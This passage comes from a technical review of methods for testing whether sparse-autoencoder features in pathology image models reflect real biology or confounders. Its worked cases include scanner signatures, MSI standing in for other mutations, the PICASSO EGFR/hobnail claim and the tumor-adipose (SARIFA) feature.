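| The two scanners | 0.684 | 0.693 | 0.696 | 0.692 |
| The four other sets | 0.614 | 0.609 | 0.610 | 0.622 |

The improvements over the original embedding are about one percentage point or less. On the two scanners, most of the gain came from using the SAE, and removing 256 features added only 0.003. On the other four sets, prediction improved on average only after 3,500 features were removed, leaving 340. It got worse on thin slices, where the AUROC fell from 0.605 with the original embedding to 0.586 after the removal.

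There is better evidence that the method finds the features that carry scanner information. Removing them made neighboring embeddings depend less on the scanner, while removing up to several hundred random features made little difference. The features that predicted relapse were mostly different from those that identified the scanner, so the SAE had at least partly separated the two kinds of information.

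In the pictures, however, most of the strongest scanner features responded to similar or identical areas of tissue in both scans, although some also responded to the empty background. A feature can therefore represent a real tissue structure and still reveal the scanner, because its strength changes from one machine to another. Suppressing such a feature would also remove some biological information. Before discarding an unnamed feature with a high scanner weight, researchers should check whether it still separates patients when all the slides come from one scanner.

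EXPOSE also can't remove features that track something its paired scans have in common. Both sets of scans came from the same tissue at the same hospital, so the patients are the same in both, and a feature that tracks ancestry or access to care would remain.

### One mutation standing in for another

A feature can respond to the tumor itself and still not detect what it seems to detect. Microsatellite instability (MSI) is a condition in which tumor cells fail to repair certain copying errors in their DNA. Colorectal tumors with MSI tend to have a recognizable appearance and certain mutations. A model that learns this appearance can therefore seem to detect each of those mutations.

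In *Assessing genotype−phenotype correlations in colorectal cancer with deep learning*, Gustav, van Treeck and colleagues (2025) trained and tested one model to predict many genetic changes at once, using slides from 1,912 patients in seven cohorts. In the main test cohorts, the AUROC was 0.93 for MSI, 0.86 for *RNF43* mutations and 0.78 for *BRAF* mutations. But the properties the model predicted well mostly occurred together with MSI, and its predictions depended considerably on MSI's appearance. The model also detected some subtler patterns for individual mutations.

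*RNF43* is one of the mutations that Howard and colleagues could no longer detect when they kept each hospital's slides out of either the training or the test set. Gustav and colleagues predicted it well in cohorts their model had not trained on, so a hospital signature is an unlikely explanation for their result. But a feature with an AUROC of 0.86 for *RNF43* could be detecting MSI instead. Testing at other hospitals doesn't expose this shortcut if *RNF43* mutations and MSI occur together there too.

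Researchers can look for it by testing tumors with and without MSI separately. *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images* (Dawood, Branson and colleagues, 2026) did this for various linked properties in 8,221 patients with breast, colorectal, lung or endometrial cancer. Accuracy in predicting one property varied substantially with the status of the others. The Pathologist's *Are AI Models Cheating in Biomarker Predictions?* (2026) reports that accuracy often fell when the researchers compared only tumors of the same grade or with a similar number of mutations.

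The University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology* reports that deep learning reached just over 80% accuracy on some tasks, while the pathologist's grade alone gave about 75%. In those tasks, much of what a feature contributes may already be in the pathologist's report.

A feature's AUROC can fall within a subgroup even when the model uses no shortcut. High-grade tumors, for example, resemble one another more than tumors in general do, so they are harder to tell apart. A feature whose AUROC falls from 0.85 to 0.75 among them may still carry information beyond grade, but if it falls to 0.5, the feature was probably a proxy for grade.

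This kind of shortcut calls for a different labeling response than a stain or a fold does. A team that has named a feature "*RNF43* pattern" may only need to rename it after MSI. Some of the descriptions that Lazard and colleagues' SCOPE produces for mutations could need a similar correction, because an accurate description of the tissue can be attached to the wrong genetic change.

### Artifacts that carry information

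Some features are hard to classify as either disease or artifact. Tissue shrinks when a laboratory fixes it in formalin and removes its water. In some tumors, this shrinkage pulls nests of cancer cells away from the surrounding tissue, leaving an empty gap on the slide called a retraction cleft. The gap is an artifact because the shrinkage happens after the tissue has left the body.

Still, the clefts don't appear around every tumor. Dermatopathologists use them as a clue to basal cell carcinoma. In breast cancer, Acs and colleagues reported in 2007 that early tumors with extensive clefts had more often spread to the lymph nodes and had worse outcomes. A likely explanation is that these tumors attach differently to the tissue around them and shrinkage makes the difference visible.

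Unlike the stain feature in the two-hospital example, a cleft feature could still separate patients with good and bad outcomes within a single hospital, where all the tissue goes through much the same process. But a laboratory with a different fixation routine might produce more or fewer clefts, so a cutoff from one hospital might fail at another. A team that suppressed every feature that came from processing would lose this information about outcomes.

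The philosopher Cameron Buckner made a general argument about such cases in *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning* (2020). Adversarial examples are images altered too slightly for people to notice, but enough to make a network misclassify them. Many researchers had thought the network was responding to meaningless noise. In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues altered images so that a network mistook them for another class, labeled them with that wrong class, and trained a new network on them. The new network still classified many ordinary images correctly, so the slight changes must have carried information about the real classes.

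Buckner suggests that some of the patterns that networks detect and people can't see may be artifacts of how the network processes the image, rather than real properties of the objects in it. He compares them to lens flare, the bright shapes that appear in a photograph when light scatters inside the camera. A viewer who knows how flare arises can use it to work out where the sun was, but one who doesn't may mistake it for an object in the sky. Buckner concludes that discarding such patterns can lose useful information, and that using them without understanding them is dangerous.

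The comparison also applies to clefts, although they arise in the laboratory and not in a network. Someone who knows that shrinkage causes them will expect them to change with how the tissue is fixed and won't look for them in living tissue.

The main objection is that a feature's origin doesn't matter if the feature predicts well. Gleason's patterns helped patients for decades even though he didn't know why some tumors formed neat glands. If a feature predicts relapse within each of twenty hospitals that use different stains and scanners, doctors have good reason to use it even if no one can explain it. Explaining the feature may also be far harder than testing it.

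This objection is convincing for the conditions that researchers have tested. It is weaker when conditions change, because results from twenty hospitals that all use formalin can't show what would happen with another fixative. Someone who knew only a feature's AUROC would have no reason to repeat the test before a laboratory switched fixatives, but someone who knew that the feature responds to clefts would.

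Buckner's category is also hard to delimit in pathology, where processing produces nearly everything on a slide. The purple of a nucleus comes from hematoxylin, but pathologists don't dismiss dark nuclei as an artifact. An appearance that processing helped produce may still be useful. To judge whether it is, researchers also need to know how much of its variation comes from the patients and how much from the laboratory. For clefts, they could cut each tumor in half and process the two halves by different routines. If the tumors with the most clefts under one routine also have the most under the other, the differences in clefts probably come from the tumors.

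## Testing whether an unnamed feature is new knowledge

A feature can reflect the disease without being new to pathologists. It may duplicate something they already record, or match an association published years ago. Its apparent link to the disease may also be a coincidence, which is a real risk when a model has thousands of features. The tests below are ordered roughly from least to most effort.

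| Test | What a pass rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Search the literature | An obvious rediscovery | Earlier work that used other words |
| Retrain the SAE and look for the feature again | A by-product of one training run | An artifact that every run picks up |
| Test the feature within each hospital | A cue that only identifies the hospital | Confounders among a hospital's own patients |
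| Add the feature to a model of known variables | A stand-in for grade, sex or smoking | Variables that nobody recorded |
| Look for a dose-response relation | A result that rests on a few extreme patients | A confounder that also comes in degrees |
| Zero the feature, or generate images with more of it | A feature that the model ignores | Whether the model is right about the disease |
| Repeat the analysis in an outside cohort | A coincidence in the original patients | A bias that both cohorts share |
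| Compare the feature with an independent measurement | A pattern that exists only in the stained image | Whether the pattern causes anything |

A literature search takes a few hours, and the next five tests need only computer time and data the team usually already has. For PICASSO, Kim and colleagues trained an SAE in about 14 hours on one graphics processor and an image generator in almost six days on four processors. An outside cohort requires slides from other patients with known mutations or outcomes, and an independent measurement usually requires laboratory work.

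### The two features linked to EGFR

PICASSO is a good case for these tests because it comes with an explicit claim of discovery. Kim and colleagues published it in June 2026. They trained its SAE on more than 120 million patches from TCGA slides of 32 cancer types. About 10,000 of the SAE's features are active in more than 0.1% of patches. The SAE keeps 30 features for each patch, and these reproduce over 80% of the variation in the embeddings.

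The claim concerns *EGFR*, the gene for a receptor that stimulates cell growth. Doctors test lung adenocarcinomas for *EGFR* mutations because certain drugs work well against tumors that have them. Models can predict these mutations from H&E slides, but nobody fully understands how. Kim and colleagues therefore trained such a model and looked for the features behind its predictions.

They ranked the features with a method called integrated gradients. It starts with every feature at zero, raises them all together to their actual strengths, and tracks how the model's score changes along the way. The contribution of feature j is:

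contribution = cⱼ × (average slope of the score with respect to cⱼ)

Here cⱼ is the feature's actual strength. If a feature has a strength of 2 and the score rises by an average of 0.3 per unit of strength, the feature contributes 0.6. All the features' contributions add up to the total change in the score.

The two highest-ranked features both showed hobnail cells, which are tumor cells that bulge into the space inside a gland. One, the broad feature, covered hobnail glands and the stroma around them. The other, the pointed feature, covered cells whose tips taper into long points. Kim and colleagues compared the features with mutation status in 530 TCGA patients and found a correlation of 0.189 for the broad feature (p = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵) and 0.330 for the pointed one (p = 6.7 × 10⁻¹⁵). They concluded that hobnail morphology is "a previously unrecognized biomarker of EGFR mutations", but added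 that it needs validation in independent patients.

### Whether chance could explain the correlations

Squaring a feature's correlation gives the share of variance it explains, which is about 4% for the broad feature (0.189²) and about 11% for the pointed one (0.330²).

These shares make the features look weaker than they are, because a correlation with a yes-or-no outcome is limited when few patients have that outcome. If 15% of patients have the mutation, and each feature's strength follows a bell curve with the same spread in patients with and without it, the correlations correspond to AUROCs of about 0.65 and 0.76. For comparison, a complete model in *Predicting EGFR mutational status from pathology images using a real-world dataset* (Pao, Biggs and colleagues, 2023) reached 0.87 in other patients.

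The p-values need more care. A p-value of 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ means that a correlation this strong would arise by chance about once in 77,000 tries if the feature had no link to the mutation. But PICASSO has about 10,000 features. If someone tested all of them and none had a real link, the expected number of correlations this strong would be:

10,000 × 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ = 0.13

The Bonferroni correction uses this calculation, multiplying each p-value by the number of tests. It raises the broad feature's p-value to 0.13, above the usual threshold of 0.05, and the pointed feature's to 6.7 × 10⁻¹¹, still far below it. Among 10,000 features of pure noise in 530 patients, the strongest correlation would typically be about 0.17. The broad feature's correlation is barely larger than 0.17, while the pointed feature's is almost twice as large as 0.17.

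Kim and colleagues write that they adjusted their p-values with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which is less strict than Bonferroni. But correlations of 0.189 and 0.330 in 530 patients give unadjusted p-values very close to the published ones, so any adjustment seems to have made almost no difference.

Multiplying the p-value by 10,000 gives a conservative bound, because Kim and colleagues chose the two features based on the model's reliance on them, not by searching 10,000 correlations for the largest. If the model had learned from different patients, it would be fair to count only two tests, and the broad feature's p-value would be 2.6 × 10⁻⁵. Many of the 10,000 features also overlap, so they amount to fewer separate tests.

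But Kim and colleagues trained the model on the same TCGA cohort. For each of ten random splits, they used 60% of the patients for training and the rest to select and test the model. During training, a model can learn any difference between mutated and unmutated tumors in its training patients, including differences that arose by chance. Ranking features by their importance to the model therefore indirectly selects features that correlate with the mutation in those patients. A correlation calculated in the same patients will partly reflect any chance differences the model learned.

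The right correction factor for the broad feature is between 2 and 10,000, but the published figures don't show where in that range it falls. The pointed feature's correlation remains significant even after a correction by a factor of 10,000, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Researchers can avoid the problem by ranking the features in one half of the patients and calculating the correlations in the other half.

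### Earlier reports of hobnail cells and EGFR

"Hobnail" is an old term, and Kim and colleagues themselves call the morphology classical. *Aggressive Types of Malignant Thyroid Neoplasms* describes the hobnail variant of papillary thyroid carcinoma, in which at least 30% of the cells have this shape. Pathologists first reported the variant in 2010, in eight patients, and the WHO later added it to its classification. Experts therefore already had a term for PICASSO's two features, and only the features' link to *EGFR* could be new.

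Pathologists had already published that link. *Is the epidermal growth factor receptor status in lung cancers reflected* (2010) reviewed the literature on three cell types (hobnail, columnar and polygonal) and several growth patterns. It found that hobnail cells were significantly associated with *EGFR* mutations and listed these cells among the good predictors of a mutation. A Chinese study of 72 tumors, *Relationship between histopathologic characteristics and epidermal growth factor receptor mutation* (2015), found the association again. The 35 tumors with mutations also came more often from women and nonsmokers.

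A still earlier study, *EGFR mutation is specific for terminal respiratory unit type adenocarcinoma* (2005), described a related appearance in different terms. It sorted 195 lung tumors by whether their cell shape and certain proteins resembled those of cells in the lung's smallest airways and air sacs. Of the 149 that did, 91 (61%) had an *EGFR* mutation, compared with 6 of the other 46 (13%). These counts give a correlation of 0.41, higher than either of PICASSO's. The two studies aren't directly comparable, because half of the 2005 tumors had the mutation and the pathologists also used protein markers. Still, pathologists could predict *EGFR* mutations from the look of a tumor long before PICASSO.

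Pao and colleagues had found hobnail cells while examining an *EGFR* model. Pathologists reviewed the patches that most influenced the model in 49 samples. When the most common cell type was hobnail or columnar, the model was more than 1.5 times as likely to predict a mutation as no mutation, though the trend wasn't statistically significant. Hobnail cells appeared in five of the six most influential patches from a tumor that the model correctly called mutated, but also in two of the six from a tumor that it correctly called unmutated.

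The claim that hobnail morphology was an unrecognized biomarker is therefore wrong. A literature search would have found the 2010 review, whose abstract contains both "EGFR" and "hobnail". The 2005 and 2015 studies would have been harder to find, because the first doesn't use the word "hobnail" in its abstract and the second is in Chinese. Anyone claiming a new association should first search for descriptions of the pattern as well as its name, in more than one language.

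The result supports the method, because PICASSO's two leading features matched an association that pathologists had found by eye, even though nobody had set it up to look for hobnail cells. Tests with known answers are valuable because a useless method can also produce convincing explanations. Lazard and colleagues tried a common approach that scores each term by how similar its embedding is to the image's. Its descriptions scored 0.11 out of 1 on MorphoRecoveryBench, not clearly better than randomly chosen terms. Making the terms compete to explain each patch raised the score to 0.47.

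PICASSO may also have refined a known sign. The earlier abstracts describe hobnail cells in general, whereas its feature responds to pointed ones. To test this, pathologists could score pointed and ordinary hobnail cells separately, without seeing the mutation results, and check whether the pointed ones predict mutations better.

### Further tests on the same slides

An SAE trained from another seed may learn different features, so the next step is to look for the two *EGFR* features in other SAEs. Kim and colleagues trained SAEs at five sparsity levels, from 10 to 100 active features per patch, and chose the one with 30. They could search the other four for a close match to the pointed feature. A match would make it less likely that the distinction between pointed and ordinary hobnail cells came from a single training run.

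Testing within each hospital also takes little work, but the published correlations pool all the hospitals in TCGA. *EGFR* mutations are more common in women, nonsmokers and patients of Asian ancestry, so hospitals with different patients will have different mutation rates. Hospitals also stain slides differently, which could inflate the pooled correlations, although stain alone can't explain features that pathologists recognize as hobnail cells. Researchers can avoid this by averaging each hospital's correlation, giving more weight to hospitals with more patients.

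The next test is whether the feature adds anything to what doctors already know. A researcher would first predict the mutation from the same patient characteristics (sex, smoking and ancestry) and the tumor's growth pattern, then add the feature and see whether predictions improve in patients who weren't used to fit the model. The 2005 study shows why growth pattern should be included. If the pointed feature only marks tumors that resemble the small airways, it could predict mutations fairly well across all 195 tumors but would do no better than chance among the 149 of that type.

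Pao and colleagues' results suggest that the surrounding tissue matters too. They looked for the combinations of findings most strongly tied to each prediction. Hobnail cells were tied to a predicted mutation when they appeared with fibrosis and a lepidic pattern, in which tumor cells grow along the walls of the air sacs, and to a prediction of no mutation when they appeared with inflammation and solid sheets of tumor. With only 49 samples, the exact combinations are uncertain, but a hobnail feature may be of little use by itself.

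In a dose-response relation, more of the feature goes with more of the outcome. To test for one, researchers could divide the 530 patients into five groups of 106, ordered from least to most of the pointed feature. A mutation rate that climbed steadily across the groups would be good evidence. If only the top group had a raised rate, the correlation of 0.330 would depend on that fifth of the patients. This is plausible, since the pointed feature is the less common of the two. Even a steady climb wouldn't rule out stain darkness as the explanation, because it also comes in degrees.

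### What ablation and generated images show

Ablation comes closer to an experiment because the researcher changes something and observes the effect, but the change is only to the model. Kim and colleagues used ablation on a model that detects breast cancer in lymph nodes. In 1,000 images that the model had classified as tumor, they zeroed features in order of importance. Removing the top five changed the prediction to "normal" in more than 80% of the images. The model therefore depends on those features, and pathologists found that the two most important ones showed tumor cells.

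Kim and colleagues' experiment with tissue folds shows why a classifier's dependence on a feature isn't evidence that the feature is related to disease. They deliberately trained a tumor classifier on biased data in which the folds appeared in normal tissue. It detected 99.0% of tumors in validation images with the same bias, but only 61.2% in images with the bias reversed, where the folds appeared in tumor tissue. When they zeroed five fold features, without retraining the classifier, it detected 95.0% of tumors in the reversed images.

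Ablating the fold features had a large effect on the predictions, even though folds are only accidents of slide preparation. A large ablation effect is therefore not evidence about cancer, since by that reasoning folds would protect against it.

The result is impressive as a fix for a known shortcut. Kim and colleagues found the five features by labeling 2,000 patches by hand as folded or clean, training a simple classifier to tell them apart, and using generated images to check the features it relied on. But they knew what the shortcut was and could see it. The method needs labeled examples of an artifact, so it can't find one that nobody has thought of. The published figures also cover only tumors, so we can't tell whether the corrected classifier raised more false alarms on normal tissue.

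Ablation can also miss real associations. If hobnail cells and a lepidic pattern nearly always occur together in mutated tumors, a model may use only the lepidic pattern. Zeroing the hobnail feature would then leave its predictions unchanged, even though hobnail cells are a sign of the mutation.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) discuss this problem in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* for Shapley values, which divide the credit for a prediction among the model's inputs. Researchers had disagreed over which of the two main ways to calculate them is correct, and Chen and colleagues argue that the choice depends on the purpose. When a bank refuses a loan, its explanation needs to be true to the model, because the customer wants to know what the model used. A biologist looking for genes behind a disease needs an explanation that is true to the data, so a gene that varies along with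 the one the model used should get some credit too. Su-In Lee, the senior author of that paper, is also a senior author of PICASSO. The *EGFR* analysis in PICASSO uses a method that is true to the model to support a claim about tumors.

Generated images help with a different problem, working out what a feature shows. PICASSO's two *EGFR* features looked alike in example patches. When Kim and colleagues increased each one separately in generated images, the broad feature added glands and stroma, while the pointed feature mostly made the cells lining the glands longer and darker. Without this step, pathologists might have given both features the same label.

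However, the images can also change in ways unrelated to the feature. Qin and colleagues, who also generate images from SAE features, report that steering one feature at a time often produced unrelated changes or visible artifacts. The generated tissue was more coherent when they steered toward the whole pattern of features found in real examples. PICASSO changes one feature at a time but uses a different foundation model, so it may or may not have the same problem. A pathologist could check by looking for real patches that differ in the same way as the generated ones.

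Qin and colleagues state in a footnote that "counterfactual" refers to the model's predictions and not to a formal causal model. This distinction matters when the results look like a dose-response relation. In one region of tissue, they raised the steering strength from zero to 40%, and the predicted probability of the target class rose from 0.021 to 0.999. This increase shows how sensitive the model is to steering, but only data from patients can show whether the disease becomes more likely as the pattern becomes more prominent.

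The same limit applies to what Kim and colleagues call an in-silico clinical trial. They increased the lymphocyte features in breast cancer slides from 76 patients, to imitate a therapy that infuses patients with their own immune cells, and a survival model predicted lower risk. The model had evidently learned to associate more lymphocytes with longer survival. That association could be real even if the therapy doesn't work, since lymphocytes might gather in tumors that were less dangerous anyway. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the simulation can't replace a clinical trial.

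### Gene expression as an independent measurement

All the tests so far use the same kind of stained image. Spatial transcriptomics provides separate evidence by measuring which genes are active at each spot in a slice of tissue. Researchers can compare where those genes are active with where the feature appears in the same slice.

Kim and colleagues did this for the *EGFR* features with 7,505 spots from two patients with lung adenocarcinoma. The broad feature correlated with *CXCR4* (0.45), a gene active in many immune cells, and with *EGFR* itself (0.29). Genes associated with the broad feature were often involved in activating T cells. The pointed feature correlated with *ACE2* and *PROX1* (both 0.41), and its associated genes were often involved in cell migration.

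The number of spots makes this evidence look stronger than it is, because the spots come from only two patients. Neighboring spots resemble each other, and differences between the two patients can create a correlation by themselves. Suppose one patient has more of a feature and a more active gene, with a difference of one and a half standard deviations in both, but the feature and the gene's activity are unrelated within each patient. Pooling equal numbers of spots from the two patients would still give a correlation of 0.36. Calculating the correlation separately for each patient would avoid this problem, and studying more patients would show whether the result is typical.

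The correlation of 0.29 with *EGFR* activity also doesn't confirm the link to the mutation, because a tumor can have high activity without a mutation in the gene. The gene maps do suggest that the broad feature is a mixture. Its link to immune genes fits the generated images, in which it added stroma as well as hobnail glands.

Vilars and colleagues developed a stricter comparison in their BioScore benchmark (November 2026), which covers 27 tissue sections from 13 organs. They group similar SAE features and score each group on how well it follows one cell type without following others:

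quality = ρ − 3U

Here ρ is the correlation between the group's activity and the cell type's marker genes. U is a penalty that applies when the group tracks other cell types more closely than expected. For example, suppose a group has a correlation of 0.5 with plasma cells, and plasma cells have a correlation of 0.6 with B cells because the two often occur together. A group that tracked only plasma cells would have a correlation of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 with B cells. If the actual correlation is 0.45, the extra 0.15 suggests that the group also responds to B cells. U combines these excesses across the other cell types.

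Without the penalty, the 52 cell types in the benchmark matched only 34 to 43 different groups, depending on the foundation model, because some groups matched several cell types at once. With the penalty, they matched 46 to 51. PICASSO's broad feature might do badly on such a test because it follows both tumor and immune genes.

Vilars and colleagues also included models trained on ordinary photographs as a control. These scored 0.214 to 0.232, compared with 0.299 to 0.371 for the pathology models. A feature can therefore partly match a gene map just by picking up general differences in color and texture, so a correlation such as 0.41 is hard to interpret without a similar baseline.

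Gene markers can also mislead. In the BioScore data, a set of genes that normally identifies mesothelial cells, which line the body's cavities, tracked ovarian cancer instead. A researcher who relied on the gene list alone would have named a cancer feature after a normal cell. Vilars and colleagues dropped that set, and a board-certified pathologist compared the remaining maps with the H&E slides.

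### Stomach bacteria and mesosomes

Biologists using microscopes dismissed real bacteria in the human stomach for much of the twentieth century. They also believed for about two decades in a bacterial structure that was an artifact.

Several doctors had reported spiral bacteria in the stomach by the early 1900s. Others suspected contamination, since stomach acid seemed too strong for bacteria to survive. In 1954 the American doctor Eddy Palmer examined biopsies from more than 1,000 patients and found no spiral bacteria, probably because his stain showed them poorly. This seemed to settle the question for many doctors.

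In 1979 Robin Warren, a pathologist in Perth, Australia, noticed curved bacteria on an inflamed stomach biopsy. A silver stain made them much easier to see, and he later found them in many other inflamed stomachs. He and Barry Marshall grew the bacteria in the laboratory in 1982. The culture, an independent measurement, showed that the bacteria were alive and belonged to an unfamiliar species, now called *Helicobacter pylori*.

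Growing the bacteria in culture didn't show that they caused disease, because they might have more readily colonized stomachs that were already inflamed. Marshall drank a culture in 1984 and developed stomach inflammation, but he was only one person and didn't get an ulcer. Randomized trials settled the question for ulcers by showing that they came back far less often in patients whose infection was cleared with antibiotics than in patients whose infection remained. The trials ablated the suspected cause in patients instead of in a model, so the results were evidence about the disease.

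Mesosomes are pockets of folded membrane that microscopists began to see in the 1950s in thin slices of bacteria under electron microscopes. Biologists suggested that mesosomes helped bacteria divide, copy their DNA or produce energy, and textbooks included them as a normal part of the cell. The evidence looked good by some of the standards above, because mesosomes appeared in many species and laboratories around the world could reproduce them.

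But those laboratories mostly prepared their bacteria in similar ways, using chemical fixatives that preserve the cell. In the 1970s, researchers found that the number and size of mesosomes depended on how they fixed the bacteria. When they froze cells very quickly without chemical fixatives, the large mesosomes were missing. By the early 1980s, most biologists had concluded that the chemicals produced the mesosomes.

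Years of replication failed to expose the error about mesosomes, and the question was settled only when researchers changed how they prepared the samples. Pathologists already freeze some tissue during surgery to get a quick diagnosis, so researchers could run a similar test on an unnamed feature by looking for it in frozen and formalin-fixed slices of the same tumor. A feature that appeared in both would be unlikely to come from the formalin. A feature missing from the frozen slices might only be hidden, because freezing distorts tissue too.

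## The tumor-adipose feature, from model output to pathologists' scoring

The tumor-adipose feature began as one of 200 clusters of image patches. Two pathologists later learned to score it with an ordinary microscope, and a separate group of pathologists described almost the same pattern without using a model. Researchers have therefore tested this feature in most of the steps between a model's output and a pathology report.

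### What the model's scores depended on

Wulczyn and colleagues developed their survival model on slides from 3,652 patients at the Medical University of Graz in Austria. All had stage II colorectal cancer, which has grown through the muscle of the bowel wall, or stage III, which has reached nearby lymph nodes. They tested the model on 1,239 other patients from the same years and 738 more recent ones. The AUROC for predicting death from the cancer within five years was 0.70 in the first test set and 0.69 in the second.

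To find out what the scores reflected, they tried to predict each patient's score by regression. They first used clinical variables such as age, tumor grade and lymph node spread, then the share of the patient's tumor patches that fell into each cluster. They measured the fit with R², the share of the variance in the scores that the predictions explain:

R² = 1 − (variance of the prediction errors) / (variance of the scores)

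| Used to predict the model's scores | R², first test set | R², second test set |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical variables | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Ten leading clusters | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| All 200 clusters | 0.73 | 0.80 |

With an R² of 0.18, the typical error is only about 9% smaller than it would be from guessing the average score for every patient. With all 200 clusters, the typical error falls by about half.

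The gap between 0.18 and 0.73 doesn't measure how much the model has learned beyond what pathologists know. The clinical variables didn't include tumor budding, microsatellite instability and several other known signs, because Wulczyn and colleagues couldn't evaluate them. The clusters also had an advantage because they came from the same slides that the model scored, while a clinical variable like the number of lymph nodes containing cancer can't be seen in a patch of tumor. And R² measures how well the clusters or clinical variables explain the model's scores, not patients' survival, so the clusters could explain even a useless model's scores well.

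One of the ten leading clusters, cluster 122, may reflect a flaw in the images. Pathologists described it as out-of-focus regions with mostly low-grade tumor. The model gave patches in this cluster some of the lowest risk scores, and patients in the first test set who had more of these patches got lower scores overall. The association had the same direction in the second set but could be due to chance there (p = 0.19). The low-grade tumor may explain the low scores, or blur itself may lower them. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by blurring sharp patches and scoring them again.

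Patches in the tumor-adipose cluster had the highest average risk score, 2.76, while the next-highest cluster averaged 0.97. Patches in which pathologists had marked lymphovascular invasion, meaning tumor cells inside blood or lymph vessels, averaged 1.03. The amount of the tumor-adipose feature in a patient's tumor predicted five-year survival with an AUROC of 0.66 in the first test set and 0.68 in the second, not far below the whole model's.

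A tumor usually has to grow through the bowel wall before it reaches much fat, so the feature might measure only depth. Pathologists already record depth as the T category, from T1 for the shallowest tumors to T4 for the deepest. Wulczyn and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis in T3 tumors alone, and the feature was still associated with survival.

### Teaching people to recognize it

Five of the study's authors, two pathologists and three non-pathologists, took a test of whether people could learn to recognize the feature. They first studied 50 patches from the cluster, half of them the most typical and half drawn at random. Next they judged 50 practice patches and saw the clustering program's answers. The test had 200 new patches, 100 from the cluster and 100 from elsewhere in the tumor regions.

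The non-pathologists matched the program on 90.0%, 93.0% and 95.5% of the patches, and the pathologists matched it on 87.0% and 90.5%. Guessing would have given 50%. The two pathologists agreed with each other on 93.5%, a kappa of about 0.87.

Years of pathology training gave no visible advantage, so the pattern is probably easy to see once someone has pointed it out. The pathologists may also have applied their own idea of "tumor next to fat", whereas the program grouped patches by overall resemblance. Wulczyn and colleagues deliberately kept test patches that didn't fit anyone's idea of the feature.

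The test was easier than real use in two ways. The patches from outside the cluster were chosen at random, so probably few of them were near misses, and a person could have done well just by looking for fat. Half of the test patches also had the feature, which is much rarer on a slide. Suppose a reader correctly classifies 90% of patches with the feature and 90% of those without it. If one patch in 20 has the feature, only about a third of the patches the reader marks will contain it.

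### Scoring whole cases under the microscope

*Pathologist Validation of a Machine Learning–Derived Feature for Colon Cancer Risk Stratification* (L’Imperio, Wulczyn and colleagues, 2023) tested the feature on whole cases from 258 consecutive patients with stage II or III colon cancer at a hospital in Monza, Italy. Google partly funded the study and helped design and analyze it, but the two pathologists who scored the slides worked in Monza.

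These pathologists had 8 and 12 years of experience with gastrointestinal disease. They studied and discussed the example patches from the 2021 study, looked at the pattern at several magnifications, and practiced on archived cases from their own institution. Each then examined all the tumor slides from every patient, without knowing the outcomes, and graded the feature as absent, unifocal, multifocal or widespread. They resolved disagreements together afterwards.

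They had independently chosen the same grade, out of four, in 72% of cases. When the only question was whether the feature was widespread, they agreed in 90% of cases, with a kappa of 0.69. L'Imperio and colleagues compare this kappa with published values for two signs pathologists already use in colorectal cancer, lymphovascular invasion on H&E slides (0.23 to 0.28) and tumor budding (0.41 to 0.93).

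The new feature therefore did better than one established sign and fell within the range of the other. The comparison is somewhat biased toward the new feature because the two pathologists had just practiced together, but 0.69 is still a good result for a pattern they had only recently learned.

The table gives stage-adjusted hazard ratios with 95% confidence intervals. The first three rows compare each grade with the 138 patients in whom the pathologists saw no sign of the feature. The last row is the main planned comparison, which counted the feature as present only if it was multifocal or widespread.

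| Extent of the feature | Patients | Death from any cause | Death from colon cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unifocal | 26 | 0.91 (0.46–1.78) | 0.62 (0.14–2.73) |
| Multifocal | 31 | 1.00 (0.55–1.84) | 0.79 (0.23–2.74) |
| Widespread | 63 | 1.87 (1.23–2.85) | 2.29 (1.09–4.70) |
| Multifocal or widespread, against the rest | 94 | 1.55 (1.07–2.25) | 1.86 (0.95–3.62) |

Within six years, 40 of the 63 patients in whom the feature was widespread had died (63%), compared with 71 of the other 195 (36%). Patients with smaller amounts did about as well as those with none. L'Imperio and colleagues call the association quantity-dependent, but the figures look more like a threshold than a steady rise in risk.

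The planned comparison for death from colon cancer did not reach statistical significance (p = 0.07). Only 36 patients were recorded as dying of the disease, so the study could easily have missed a real effect. The estimate of 1.86 is higher than the one for death from any cause.

The result for death from any cause is harder to explain. Most of the 123 deaths had other recorded causes, and tumor cells next to fat shouldn't affect those. If the feature raised only the risk of dying from cancer, by a factor of 1.86, the hazard ratio for all deaths should be about 1.2, not 1.55. The difference could be due to chance or to cancer deaths recorded under other causes. L'Imperio and colleagues warn that their method may have missed some cancer deaths.

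### A sign that pathologists had found themselves

Pathologists in Augsburg, Germany, had noticed something similar in their routine work. When a tumor grows into fat, scar-like stroma or inflammation usually separates the two. But in some aggressive tumors, the cancer cells lay directly against the fat cells, as if the tissue had not reacted to them. Martin, Grosser and colleagues (2021) published a definition of this pattern in *Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Areas (SARIFA)*, five months after the study by Wulczyn and colleagues.

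A tumor is SARIFA-positive if, in at least one place at its advancing edge, a tumor gland or a group of at least five tumor cells directly touches fat cells, with no stromal or inflammatory reaction in between. Martin and colleagues found this in about a quarter of 449 colon cancers that had grown into fat. Agreement between two pathologists had a kappa of 0.87 in one group of patients and 0.77 in the other. In a timed sample, an assessment took 21 seconds on average.

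*Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker* (Reitsam, Grosser and colleagues, 2024) compared the two signs. The team, which included people who had worked on each sign, looked for direct contact between tumor and fat in the patches that Wulczyn and colleagues had published.

| Patches | With direct contact |
|---|---|
| Nearest the cluster's center | 25 of 25 (100%) |
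| All patches from the cluster | 117 of 175 (66.9%) |
| Patches from outside the cluster | 0 of 125 (0%) |

In many of the other 58 cluster patches, a strip of stroma or inflammation separated the tumor from the fat. In some, only mucus from the tumor touched the fat, and a few showed inflammation or small clusters of nerve cells that resembled cancer.

The zero in the last row comes from only 125 patches, so the true rate could be as high as about 2.4%. If the cluster is of average size, it holds five of every 1,000 tumor patches, and about three of those five have direct contact. The other 995 could include as many as 24 with direct contact. The comparison shows that the center of the cluster matches SARIFA very well, but the cluster could still miss most of the places where tumor touches fat.

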